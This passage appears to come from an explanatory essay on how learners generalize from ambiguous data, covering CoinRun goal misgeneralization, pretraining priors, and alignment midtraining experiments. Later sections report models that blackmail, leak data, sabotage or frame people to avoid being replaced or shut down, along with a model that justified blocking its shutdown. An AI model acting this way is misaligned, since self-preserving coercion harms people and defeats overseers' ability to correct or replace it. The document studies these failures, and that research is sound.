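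*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar benefit from one answer from a person, in a video game where two goals had earned the same reward in training. A standard agent succeeded in 59.1 percent of new levels, and an agent that pursued both goals without asking succeeded in 65.4 percent. ACE, the paper's method, succeeded in 71.7 percent after a person chose between two pictures, one for each goal.

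### Rivals that a search will miss

A person labeling examples can only choose among the rules that the search found. Suppose the designer of the face detector wanted it to output "yes" if the face smiles or the bar is red. If she labels a smiling face with a blue bar "yes", the method will keep the head that detects smiles, which is wrong about every frowning face with a red bar. If she also labels one of those faces "yes", each head will be right about one example and wrong about the other. She could then see that neither rule is the one she meant, provided that she checks the scores and doesn't just take the better head.

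The preference for independent heads is itself an inductive bias, because it assumes that the rules worth comparing depend on separate features. It also depends on which unlabeled pictures are available. If they all showed smiles with red bars and frowns with blue ones, the heads would have to agree on every picture, and asking for a label would not help choose between them.

Searching for as many rules as possible would be a mistaken way to fix this. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) made collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any one of the four was enough to predict the label. They then tested whether a model could use each picture when the other three were random. With ordinary training, a network learned to use only the digit, so it scored almost 100 percent on the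 digit test, about 50 percent on each of the others and 62.5 percent on average.

Teney and colleagues next trained several models together and penalized them for responding to the same changes in the pixels. The models became different, but each relied on only one or a few pixels. These rules fit the training labels, but nobody would project them, in Goodman's sense. Even with 128 models, the average was only 79.2 percent. The researchers then added a second penalty, for responding to changes that don't occur in realistic pictures. With this penalty and some further training, eight models were enough to reach 85.4 percent, nearly the 85.5 percent reached by training directly on labels from the test conditions.

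The second penalty excludes rules people would find absurd, but the researchers had to provide unlabeled pictures to show what counts as realistic. Those pictures included the test images, which had the four parts in every combination. The scores also assume that someone always picks the best model for each test. In a separate experiment on detecting tumors in tissue samples, the best model for one set of hospitals was typically not the best for another. The researchers suggest that a small number of labels from the new hospital, fewer than 1,000 in their data, would be enough to choose a good model.

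The payroll program would be a harder case because its records all come from before the tax rise of 2036. Several heads trained on those records could disagree about 2036 only if someone gave them unlabeled records dated that year, and that person would already have to suspect that the date matters. Even then, nothing in the records would make a head more likely to predict the new rate of 25 percent than 15 or 30 percent.

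## CoinRun: a correct reward that two goals satisfy

The payroll records contain no example of the new tax rate because nobody has worked in 2036 yet. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) created a similar gap on purpose by training a program on a video game in which two goals earned exactly the same rewards. They then changed the game so that the two goals required different actions.

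### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any. The program that plays the game, called an agent, sees only the pixels on the screen. A computer generates many different levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorizing one sequence of moves. Langosco and colleagues trained it on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end next to a wall. Touching the coin ended the level.

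Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, and it generally ignored the coin. They got the same result with ten random seeds.

Counting coins can understate this failure, because a character running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In tests by Armstrong and colleagues, the standard agent got the coin in 59.1 percent of new levels, while a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.5 percent. They think the trained agent's extra 3.6 points probably came from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the end wall over and over with the coin in plain view behind it. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that their agent scored almost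 the same when they made the coin invisible. But Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than one that couldn't see it would, so the coin may have had a slight effect.

The failure became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels, and rarer still with a larger share. Shah and colleagues made a smaller change, placing the coin at random within the last fifth of each level, and the agent then went for the coin wherever it was. These levels ruled out simply running to the end. They still fit the rule "go to the coin if it is in the last fifth of the level, and otherwise go to the right-hand end", which is about as contrived as grue, and the agent avoided that rule because of the learner's own bias.

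A few varied examples aren't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner. The agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was often somewhere else.

### Which goal the agent learned

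The CoinRun agent might have been trying to go right, or to reach the wall, which was always at the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues tested which it was with levels in which the character could walk through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

One part of the agent's network chooses moves, and another estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the estimates to improve the choice of moves. In the levels with the permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had always been. Whether a coin was visible made no significant difference to the estimate. The agent's goal therefore seems to be "go right" if we judge by its moves, but "go to the wall" if we judge by its estimates. "Goal" is a useful summary of the agent's behavior here, but these experiments don't show that the network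 contained a single goal.

Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved its results. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, it asked only after it had already made mistakes. Further tests suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all. That makes sense, because in training the agent never had to tell the coin apart from the end of the level. If so, this also limits how well asking for help when unsure can work, since an agent that doesn't represent the coin has no reason to be unsure about it.

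### A definition that covers language models

Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal, so it gets little reward. They distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent stops doing anything sensible. To tell the two apart, they compare how probable the agent's movements would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable they would be if it were following arbitrary fixed moves. In a small grid world, a simulated agent that kept going to the place where its goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. One that moved at random when it started from a new place had a probability of 0.07. They say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

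Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in a way that doesn't require reinforcement learning. It occurs if a model in a new setting has the capabilities it needs for the intended goal, but its behavior fits a different goal instead. They count a model as capable of a task if a little extra training or a suitable prompt would make it do the task well. Behavior fits a goal if it accomplishes that goal well, whether or not the model represents the goal.

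By this definition, CoinRun counts only if the agent could easily have learned to go for the coin. Later training suggests that it could have, although the finding that its internal state didn't represent the coin might suggest otherwise. After a person had picked the coin as the goal, Armstrong and colleagues needed only 100,000 further time steps to train their agent to turn back for it, compared with 200 million for the original training.

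In one case, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights, a prompt with ten worked examples and left its weights unchanged. In each example, a user asks for the value of an expression such as x + y − 3, and the model asks for the two unknown numbers before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when the user asked for 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user had replied. The ten examples fit both "ask for whatever is unknown" and "ask at least one question before answering". The prompt also included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, so Gopher got this case wrong even though the instruction covered it.

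There is less evidence about more recent language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses both misspecified goals, where the goal people give a system is an imperfect stand-in for what they want, and misgeneralized ones. For misspecified goals, it cites an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at giving right answers. For misgeneralized goals, it still uses the coin game as its example.

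The swings that Wen and colleagues found in 2026 come close to Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization. At one checkpoint, OLMo3-32B favored continuing the count over doing the subtraction. After about 1 percent more pretraining, it favored the subtraction again, so it could probably subtract all along. But it's a stretch to call "continue the count" a goal, and "ask at least one question" is only slightly closer to one. In cases like these, the term "goal misgeneralization" adds little to saying that the model learned a different rule from the one people wanted.

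When a model acts over many steps, a competent agent with the wrong goal can do worse than one that simply breaks. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order. In training, another player often showed it the order. When they replaced that player with one that always used a wrong order, the agent followed it and collected repeated penalties, while an agent that did nothing would have scored about zero.

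### Whether the reward was correct

Shah and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can happen even when the designer's specification is correct. This is true of CoinRun if the specification is the program that computes the game's rewards. That program covers every level, including those with the coin in the middle, and it gives 10 for getting the coin and nothing for running past it.

The claim that the reward is correct is much weaker if only the rewards given in training count. Suppose Priya writes a program that gives 10 for touching the coin, and Tom writes one that gives 10 for reaching the right-hand end. Both train an agent from the same random seed on levels with the coin at that end. The agents receive the same rewards at the same moments, so they end up with the same weights. In new levels with the coin elsewhere, both agents run past it. Priya calls this goal misgeneralization,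 but Tom wanted an agent that behaves this way.

The essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* makes the same point in general terms. The agent isn't trained in the new environment, so the scores the reward function would give it there can't explain its behavior, which depends on the rewards it received in training and on its inductive biases. The essay therefore calls a failure "outer misalignment" if the main cause was wrong rewards, and "inner misalignment" if it was the learner's inductive bias. CoinRun is a case of inner misalignment, because none of the rewards the agent received was wrong.

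But it is hard to say what the learner should have done instead. A learner with the opposite bias would have done what Priya wanted instead of what Tom wanted, and the rewards fit both wishes equally well. Langosco and colleagues accept that the games leave the link between situations and rewards underspecified, which makes the failure unavoidable if the learner's biases don't match the intended behavior. The learner is easier to fault where it had relevant evidence. The agent with the colored spheres could observe its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following the other player. The maze agent headed for the corner even when its training rewards no longer fully fit that goal.

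In Armstrong and colleagues' view, the training data don't contain enough detail to determine the real goal, so the AI picks the simplest goal that fits. This explanation is convincing for CoinRun, since the designer could have moved a few coins. As a general standard it is too strict, because every finite set of examples leaves something out, so every designer would fail it. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* suggests deciding in advance what the reward function has to cover and what the training process should handle. For example, people who build a narrow system feel that they shouldn't have to provide training data against kidnapping, but with a very general system it is less clear that they can leave it out.

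Reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization need different remedies. This is true even if the training data count as the specification, which would make the specification incomplete in CoinRun and in every other case of goal misgeneralization. In the boat-racing game, driving in circles earned more points, so more varied races scored in the same way might not have helped. The designer had to change the scoring. In CoinRun the designer could leave the scoring alone and change 2 percent of the levels. *Pop quiz*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, makes the same distinction. It recommends fixing the feedback on the actual training data if that feedback was bad, and varying the data or changing the learner's bias if it was good. Correcting a reward for situations that never come up in training doesn't change the model.

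The line between outer and inner misalignment is harder to draw when people give the rewards. *Pop quiz* describes an AI system that learns to write changes to software. In training, programmers correctly judge whether each change is useful, and the system is rewarded when they accept one. After its release, the system forces people to spend their days accepting useless changes. Most of the more than ten alignment researchers who were asked classified this as outer misalignment. A second version adds that the system had planned this all along and wrote useful changes to trick the programmers, and almost everyone classified that version as inner misalignment. But the second story is only the first with more detail, so the researchers can't have been applying one consistent test. The cases are hard to classify because nobody wrote down a reward for every situation. The programmers may have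 been rewarding useful changes or whatever makes a person click "accept", and in training those were the same thing.

A real case has the same problem. OpenAI used people's ratings to train the language model InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training included few harmful questions and so fit the goal of giving informative answers. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first, so they might have rated such advice highly. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings of harmful answers were inconsistent. If so, there may be no definite answer to whether the ratings were wrong or the model generalized badly.

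Even a reward written as a program can fail to determine which goal the designer intended. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. When they then offered it a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time. They call this a failure only on the assumption that the designer wanted lines, and it would be a success if the designer had wanted yellow things.

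### Levels that separate the goals

A reward program that covers every level is still useful because it can score new levels as soon as someone makes them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues build a training method on this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can do as well as possible by the unintended goal while doing badly by the intended one. For example, a maze is usually distinguishing if the cheese is far from the corner, but not if the cheese is in the corner.

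They prove that ordinary training can return an agent with the wrong goal if levels that distinguish the two goals are rare enough. Suppose an agent's score on each maze lies between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in one maze out of 100. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 point in that maze, so its average is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Real training rarely finds the best policy, and if it stops within 0.02 of the best average, it may stop at this agent. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often, because it leaves out the learner's biases. In CoinRun, varying 2 percent of the levels was enough to make a large difference.

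Their alternative uses regret, the shortfall from the best possible score. A second program searches for levels where the agent's regret is largest, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese, the second program moves the cheese away from the corner until ignoring it produces high regret. An agent that can see the whole maze could in principle play every maze perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If an agent's worst-case regret is at most 0.02, its average regret is at most 0.02 on any mixture of mazes, including mixtures it meets only after training.

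The designer doesn't need to know in advance which wrong goal the agent might learn, but she has to be able to generate the distinguishing levels and reward the agent correctly in them. Both are easy in a maze but hard when people have to judge each case. In the experiments, agents trained this way were less likely to learn the wrong goal than agents trained on random mazes, though some of them still did.

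### Whether infinite data would remove the problem

Whether infinite data would solve this problem depends on what the data contain. Some people who write about alignment set the problem aside by asking what a learner would do with infinite data. But infinitely many CoinRun levels from the original generator would all have the coin at the right-hand end, so they would help no more than a billion extra messages from the mail engineer's original office.

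Adding some levels with the coin elsewhere isn't always enough, even if there are infinitely many of them. Suppose that about √n of the first n levels have the coin in a random place. That is 1,000 of the first million levels, or 0.1 percent, and a million of the first trillion, or 0.0001 percent. The most that an agent can lose on average by ignoring the coin falls from 0.01 points per level to 0.00001, and keeps falling towards zero. A learner that had to get every example right would have to deal with these levels however rare they were, but reinforcement learning usually aims for a high average reward. If the share stays fixed, for example at 2 percent, ignoring the coin always lowers the average reward, and a perfect optimizer would learn not to do it.

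The remark is true if "infinite data" means every possible input, each often enough to matter, and the learner is able to find the best function. As with labeling all eight kinds of message for the mail filter, this leaves nothing for the learner to generalize to, so its bias no longer matters. People define a correct objective this way to separate what the objective rewards from how a learner generalizes, and the definition does that, but it doesn't give an engineer a way to train anything.

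It also requires a list of what is possible. The game doesn't normally generate the levels in which the character could walk through the end wall, so a learner that had seen every ordinary level would have learned nothing about them. Shah and colleagues give the example of an imaginary assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She usually met her friends in restaurants, so her choices fit both "book what Alice prefers" and "book a restaurant". Records of every dinner she had arranged up to then, and of millions of dinners by people like her, would not show that she would prefer a video call in a pandemic.

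## Bird names and cheese: what pretraining adds to fine-tuning examples

A human assistant with the same records of Alice's dinners would probably have suggested a video call in a pandemic, because she would have learned about infection from other sources. Large language models also have knowledge from outside their fine-tuning examples. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge amount of general text, and engineers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples of the behavior they want. If those examples fit several rules, what the model learned in pretraining can determine which one it follows, and engineers don't always foresee the result.

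### Old names for birds

In a 2025 study of what they called "weird generalization", Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on outdated bird names, and it began to act in other ways as if it lived in the nineteenth century. They had earlier fine-tuned models on insecure code, and those models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, treat both as cases in which training data changes a model's behavior on subjects the data doesn't cover.

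The bird examples fit at least two rules. One is to use the old names for birds and otherwise answer normally. The other is to answer everything as a nineteenth-century writer would. The rules give the same answers about birds but different answers to other questions, such as what the fastest way to cross the Atlantic is.

Some invented numbers show how pretraining could favor the second rule. Suppose one writer in a hundred in the pretraining text is from the nineteenth century, and one in a million is a modern writer who always uses the old bird names. Either would have produced the fine-tuning examples. A learner that starts from these proportions will favor the nineteenth-century writer by 10,000 to 1, whether there are ten bird names or ten thousand. As with green and grue, examples that fit both hypotheses can't change the ratio.

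On this account, fine-tuning selects among the characters a model learned to imitate in pretraining. Ye and colleagues mention two other explanations, one based on ordinary learning from patterns in the data and the other on the geometry of a network's internal activity. Each explanation implies a way to predict which data will have side effects, but according to the paper, researchers had too few examples to test the predictions.

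Whether the bird result is a failure depends on what the designer wanted. It would disappoint someone who wanted old bird names and modern ideas, but it might please someone building a Victorian naturalist character for a museum. In other cases, nobody would want the side effect. Ye and colleagues report that training on a set of business-skills examples made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which was discovered only after the model's release.

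### Predicting how far a trait spreads

Ye and colleagues tested whether people can foresee such effects. They took 64 data sets, some with more surprising effects than others, and asked machine-learning researchers to predict a behavior that each would cause. The researchers were right in 63 percent of trials and a leading language model in 86 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The 64 came from an automated search for data with side effects, so the 63 percent doesn't show how well researchers would do with ordinary training data. The search found 6,575 such data sets for eight behaviors, and many of them also changed models of other sizes and from other developers. Many data sets therefore have side effects, but a search that looks for them can't show how common they are.

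Models do not seem to be good at predicting the side effects of their own training. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) asked Qwen3.5-9B whether training it on one trait would raise, lower or not change another. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.23 with what happened.

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to make the prediction from a network's internal activity. They ran the model on the training data before fine-tuning, averaged its internal activity, and added that average to its activity while it answered test questions. This took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. In one test, they used training examples designed to make a model prefer pandas, Ronald Reagan, the United Kingdom or New York City, though the examples looked unrelated to any of them. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each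 as its favorite.

| Favorite | Before fine-tuning | Prediction | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method got the direction right in three of four cases but badly underestimated the effect for Reagan. An engineer who saw its prediction of 22 percent would not expect the model to name Reagan almost every time. Wang and colleagues also tried several strengths for the added activity and reported the best result, which probably makes the method look more accurate than it is.

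In the same study, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on insecure code, and its rate of unsafe answers rose from 40.75 to 45.4 percent. Fine-tuning on secure code raised the rate to 47.85 percent, so on this model and test the increase evidently didn't depend on the code being insecure.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, asked how much a trait spreads, given how strongly the model has learned it in the training subject. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe answers to medical questions, for example, and then counted unsafe answers to questions about medicine and about home repairs. They varied the amount of data, the speed of training and other settings. The two rates followed a rule of the form

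z(other subject) ≈ α + β × z(training subject),

where z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1 and 97.7 percent becomes 2. Suppose that α is −1 and β is 0.5. A model that gives unsafe medical answers half of the time will then give unsafe answers about home repairs 16 percent of the time. If the medical rate rises to 97.7 percent, the home-repair rate rises to 50 percent.

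For a given pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted all five models, although they came from four families. Mukherjee and colleagues could therefore fit the line to four models and use it to predict the fifth. Typical predictions accounted for 67 percent of the variation in unsafe answers and 94 percent of the variation in excessive flattery. In one of the exceptions, a model trained on unsafe advice about extreme sports had a slope of 0.16 for medical questions, while the others had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

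Common ways of restraining training, such as keeping the weights small, mostly moved a model along its line without changing the slope, so they would reduce the spread of a trait only by teaching the trait less well. Changing only the last three layers did lower the slope for unsafe answers, but it made no difference for flattery. The line is useful to someone who already knows which trait to look for and has measured the two subjects on other models, but it would not have led Betley and colleagues to ask their bird model what year it was.

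Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied how a trait spreads from one setting to another. A chatbot usually receives instructions before a conversation starts, such as "You are a helpful assistant" or a description of a character to play. The researchers trained each model to show one of four behaviors, such as mentioning goblins, under one set of instructions, and then tested it under others. Two starting models, four behaviors and 15 sets of instructions gave 120 fine-tuned models.

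Habits learned under the helpful-assistant instructions spread widely, while those learned under instructions that put the network in an unusual internal state tended to stay confined to those instructions. The more unusual the state, the more confined the habit tended to be (the correlation was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other). Zhao and colleagues infer that a model has a default character that influences all the others, so training that changes the default changes them too. When they moved the settings closer to the default before training, habits generally spread further, which is better evidence than the correlation alone.

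### The same cheeses for two reasons

These studies mostly concern unintended side effects. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used the same influence deliberately. A *model spec* is a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave. Li and colleagues had a language model write many articles and other texts discussing such a document, then trained a model on these texts between pretraining and fine-tuning, a stage they call *midtraining*.

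Li and colleagues' simplest experiment used preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone might prefer cream cheese because it is cheap, because it is American, or because of its taste. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on texts that explained the preferences by the value of affordable things, and another copy on texts that explained them by attachment to American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same examples about cheese.

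The copies differed on subjects that the cheese examples didn't mention. The first consistently preferred cheaper items in art, transportation and fashion, and the second was more likely to endorse pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Li and colleagues repeated the training four times with different random seeds. Since the fine-tuning examples were identical, the difference must have come from the texts.

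This doesn't yet show that the texts changed what the model learned from the cheese examples. A model that reads many documents praising American culture might become more pro-American without any cheese examples. Li and colleagues checked for this and found that copies without the cheese fine-tuning generalized less well. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested six models to see whether the texts and cheese examples together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

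Baines and colleagues made twelve comparisons, one for each value in each model. The combined effect was clearly larger than the sum of the separate effects in six of them and marginally larger in one. In the other five, there was no clear difference. Llama showed an extra effect for American values but none for affordability. In three of the models, the American texts had a stronger effect without the cheese examples than with them. Baines and colleagues trained each model only once and had to reconstruct some of the materials, so they may have missed some real effects. Their results still suggest that much of the texts' effect is direct, and that their effect on what models learn from ambiguous examples is smaller and varies between models.

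### From cheese to blackmail

Li and colleagues then tried midtraining on a safety problem. In their test, a model works as a company's e-mail agent and reads in the messages that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. Li and colleagues wrote a spec about accepting replacement, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They then fine-tuned the models on single questions and answers in which the model behaved as the spec describes and wrote out its reasoning.

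The table gives the share of tests in which each model behaved harmfully, along with Baines and colleagues' measurements of the same published models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, Baines and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, Li and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, Baines and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment training | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Questions and answers only | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
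| Midtraining, then questions and answers | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The important comparison is between the last two rows, because the questions and answers alone already helped. Midtraining made a large difference to Qwen2.5-32B but little difference to Qwen3-32B, where the gap was 7 points in the original tests and about 3 in the repeat. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B reached almost zero without midtraining if they gave it enough worked answers. For that model, the spec's main benefit was to cut the number of examples needed by a factor of about ten.

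In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (July 2026), de la Fuente and Conmy found that the published models had become worse at GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Li and colleagues hadn't measured this loss. It probably came from the fine-tuning rather than the midtraining texts. The fine-tuning answers were written by Anthropic's Claude, and training a model on another model's writing can damage its abilities. Mixing in ordinary questions that Qwen3-32B had answered itself recovered most of the lost accuracy and kept harmful behavior low. The same questions with answers by a Claude model didn't help.

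They also found that later training on harmless material could erase the good behavior, though it survived better in models that had gone through midtraining. Other groups report the same weakness. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that the advantage of their value documents disappeared after 5,000 unrelated training examples. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported that the effects of documents about badly behaved AI tended to disappear when the company trained the model to reason. On realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AI.

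### Actions with and without reasons

Anthropic had seen similar behavior in its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to remove it from Claude Sonnet 4. Researchers gave the model a goal and a chance to pursue it by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22 percent of the tests.

Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious remedy, training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model faced similar situations and didn't take the opportunity to misbehave. This reduced misconduct only to 15 percent. They then produced new transcripts by adding an instruction that made the model think about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. The model's actions in these transcripts were as good as before, but it now explained them. Training on these transcripts reduced misconduct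 to about 3 percent.

The result makes sense given the rules that each set of transcripts fits. A transcript in which the model answers its other e-mails and ignores the compromising one fits "never coerce people", but it also fits "do the routine tasks first" and "ignore personal messages". If the model adds that it would be wrong to use an affair as leverage, the transcript fits those other two rules much less well. The model learns to produce the reason along with the action, so the reason narrows the choice of rule as any other part of an example does. It can narrow the choice much more than repeating the action, which may add little, just as a second copy of the same e-mail gave the mail engineer's learner no new information.

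In the best training set, a person asks for advice about an ethical dilemma and the model gives a careful answer. These conversations resembled the tests less than the original transcripts did, but three million tokens of them worked as well as about 85 million tokens of transcripts that resembled the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader set of checks. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's written principles, misconduct rose to 19 percent, so the quality of the answers mattered a lot.

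An experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy makes it less certain that the model understood the reasons. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with each final answer in a box, then tested whether it would also box its answers to other kinds of question, such as requests for gift ideas. After training on the examples alone, it did so 10.3 percent of the time. When they put the sentence "I always put my final answer in a box" before each training answer, with the formatting command in place of the last words, the rate rose to 94.5 percent. But when the added sentence said only that the question came from a larger set of problems, the rate was still 62.5 percent.

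They have no explanation for the last figure. Other irrelevant sentences gave rates from 21.5 percent upward, so some of the benefit of adding a reason may not depend on its content. The relevant sentence still worked best, partly because a model that has just written that it always boxes its answers is likely to continue with a box. That doesn't fully explain the effect, which remained when the sentence appeared at different places in the training answers. Anthropic's transcripts contained much richer reasons, and nobody has run the same control on them.

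### Two percent of the examples

Baines and colleagues designed a test in which midtraining should be most likely to work. They invented a world where an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. Under the Charter rule, the clerk follows a written charter that favors qualified crews with the fewest voyages that year and never mentions cost. Under the Coin rule, the clerk picks the cheapest crew. In all 8,192 fine-tuning examples, the two rules select the same crew.

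After midtraining on 190 million tokens of text about the charter, mixed with an equal amount of general text, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter in 90 percent of the new cases where the rules gave different answers. After midtraining on texts about profit, it chose the cheapest crew in 92 percent of them. Here the fine-tuning examples were completely ambiguous, and the midtraining texts determined which rule the model followed.

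Baines and colleagues next replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 percent, with cases where the clerk chose the other way. The charter model now followed the charter in only 13 percent of cases, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew in 46 percent. They were surprised that so few examples could outweigh so much text.

It is less surprising if we think of the texts as setting a prior. Suppose a learner begins by thinking the charter rule a million times more probable than the profit rule, and each of the 164 new examples is only 10 percent less probable under the charter rule. Together the new examples multiply the odds by 0.9^164, or about 3 in 100 million, which turns a million to one in favor of the charter rule into about 30 to one against it. The 8,028 ambiguous examples don't change the odds. The prior alone can decide between the rules only when all the examples are equally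 probable under both. In CoinRun, too, varying the coin's position in 2 percent of the levels made a large difference.

This is useful to engineers, because a few well-chosen examples can correct a bad prior. But real training sets contain mistakes, and a few of those can overturn a good prior just as easily. The safety test showed a milder version of this effect. When Baines and colleagues made 2 percent of the fine-tuning answers violate the spec, harmful behavior in the midtrained Qwen2.5-32B rose from 6 to 31 percent, compared with 65 percent in a model that had skipped midtraining.

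Another experiment tested whether a model follows rules that it has only read about. This time the fine-tuning examples always followed the charter, but they illustrated only five of its seven clauses. The other two appeared only in the midtraining texts. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses 19 percent of the time without midtraining on the charter and 53 percent of the time with it. For Gemma 3 27B, the rate rose from 26 to 37 percent. The gain shrank when the texts described the two clauses without working through any cases.

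In the payroll example, these results suggest that a language model trained on texts about the law that raises the tax in 2036 would know the law but might still deduct 20 percent. Most of the evidence comes from one invented world with one training run per condition, and Baines and colleagues expect that AI companies have better methods than the published ones. Kutasov and colleagues, for instance, report that the effect of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, though they used only tasks that rewarded harmless behavior, which would tend to preserve the effect.

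### Pretraining and entrenchment

Pretraining gives a model something like Goodman's entrenchment, because it makes the model's predictions depend on how people have used words. In the human text a model learns from, people often call emeralds green and almost never call them grue.

The resemblance is only partial, because Goodman's measure counts how often people have projected a predicate, whereas a model also learns which things occur together in text. Most text is modern, so a simple count would favor a modern writer. Betley's bird model instead wrote like someone from an earlier era, because old bird names are rare in modern writing and common in old books.

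Engineers can also change the record. Entrenchment in Goodman's sense takes generations of speakers, but Li and colleagues gave a model a new reason for liking cream cheese by generating the documents they needed. Changing the record is easier to justify here than in Goodman's case, where the main objection to entrenchment was that the color of the next emerald doesn't depend on what people have said. But the right answer for an engineer's model depends on what she wants, and she can write that down.

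Pretraining text is often a poor guide to what designers want. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 resorted to blackmail because its safety training covered mostly ordinary conversations. In a situation the training didn't cover, they suggest, the model reverted to its "pretraining prior". It treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. Many AI characters in science fiction resist being shut down. In support of this explanation, they found that the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

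They therefore wrote stories in which AI characters act well. The stories didn't mention blackmail, but together with documents about the company's principles, they reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. This is good evidence that expectations from general text were at least part of the cause. Kutasov and colleagues are not sure which features of the stories mattered.

A pretrained model's preferences are also less stable than an entrenched vocabulary. Wen and colleagues' study of saved checkpoints found that a model could switch from one rule to another and back, on the same prompt, within about 2 percent of its pretraining. An engineer who relies on these preferences has to check them in the specific checkpoint she will fine-tune.

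### Whether a written specification ends the regress

An engineer who relies on a spec to explain the intended behavior still faces a practical version of Kripke's regress, because the model may not respond to the spec's words as she would.

Li and colleagues observed this problem directly. They trained models on a spec that listed five rules without explaining them, then gave the models opportunities to do harm. Some models cited their own safety rules as grounds for the harmful action, at a rate of 20 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and 6 percent in Qwen3-32B.

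The researchers then tried two longer versions of the spec, both about the same length. One divided each rule into many more specific rules, and the other explained each rule's purpose. The extra rules reduced this kind of misuse to 12 percent in the first model and 2 percent in the second. The explanations reduced it to 2 percent and zero. Both additions helped, so the regress doesn't make explaining pointless. Explanations of purpose probably worked better because people who know what a rule is for can see when an action defeats it, and the text a model learns from contains many arguments of that kind. But the comparison comes from two related models and one small set of rules.

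Kutasov and colleagues give an example of training that changed how a model interpreted the same instruction. The model was told to serve American interests, and it discovered that someone was about to shut it down. Before the new training, it reasoned that it had to prevent the shutdown because it could no longer serve American interests afterward, and it called blackmail "an ethical gray area". After training on advice about ethical dilemmas, it wrote that it was meant to serve those interests "through legitimate means" and accepted the shutdown.

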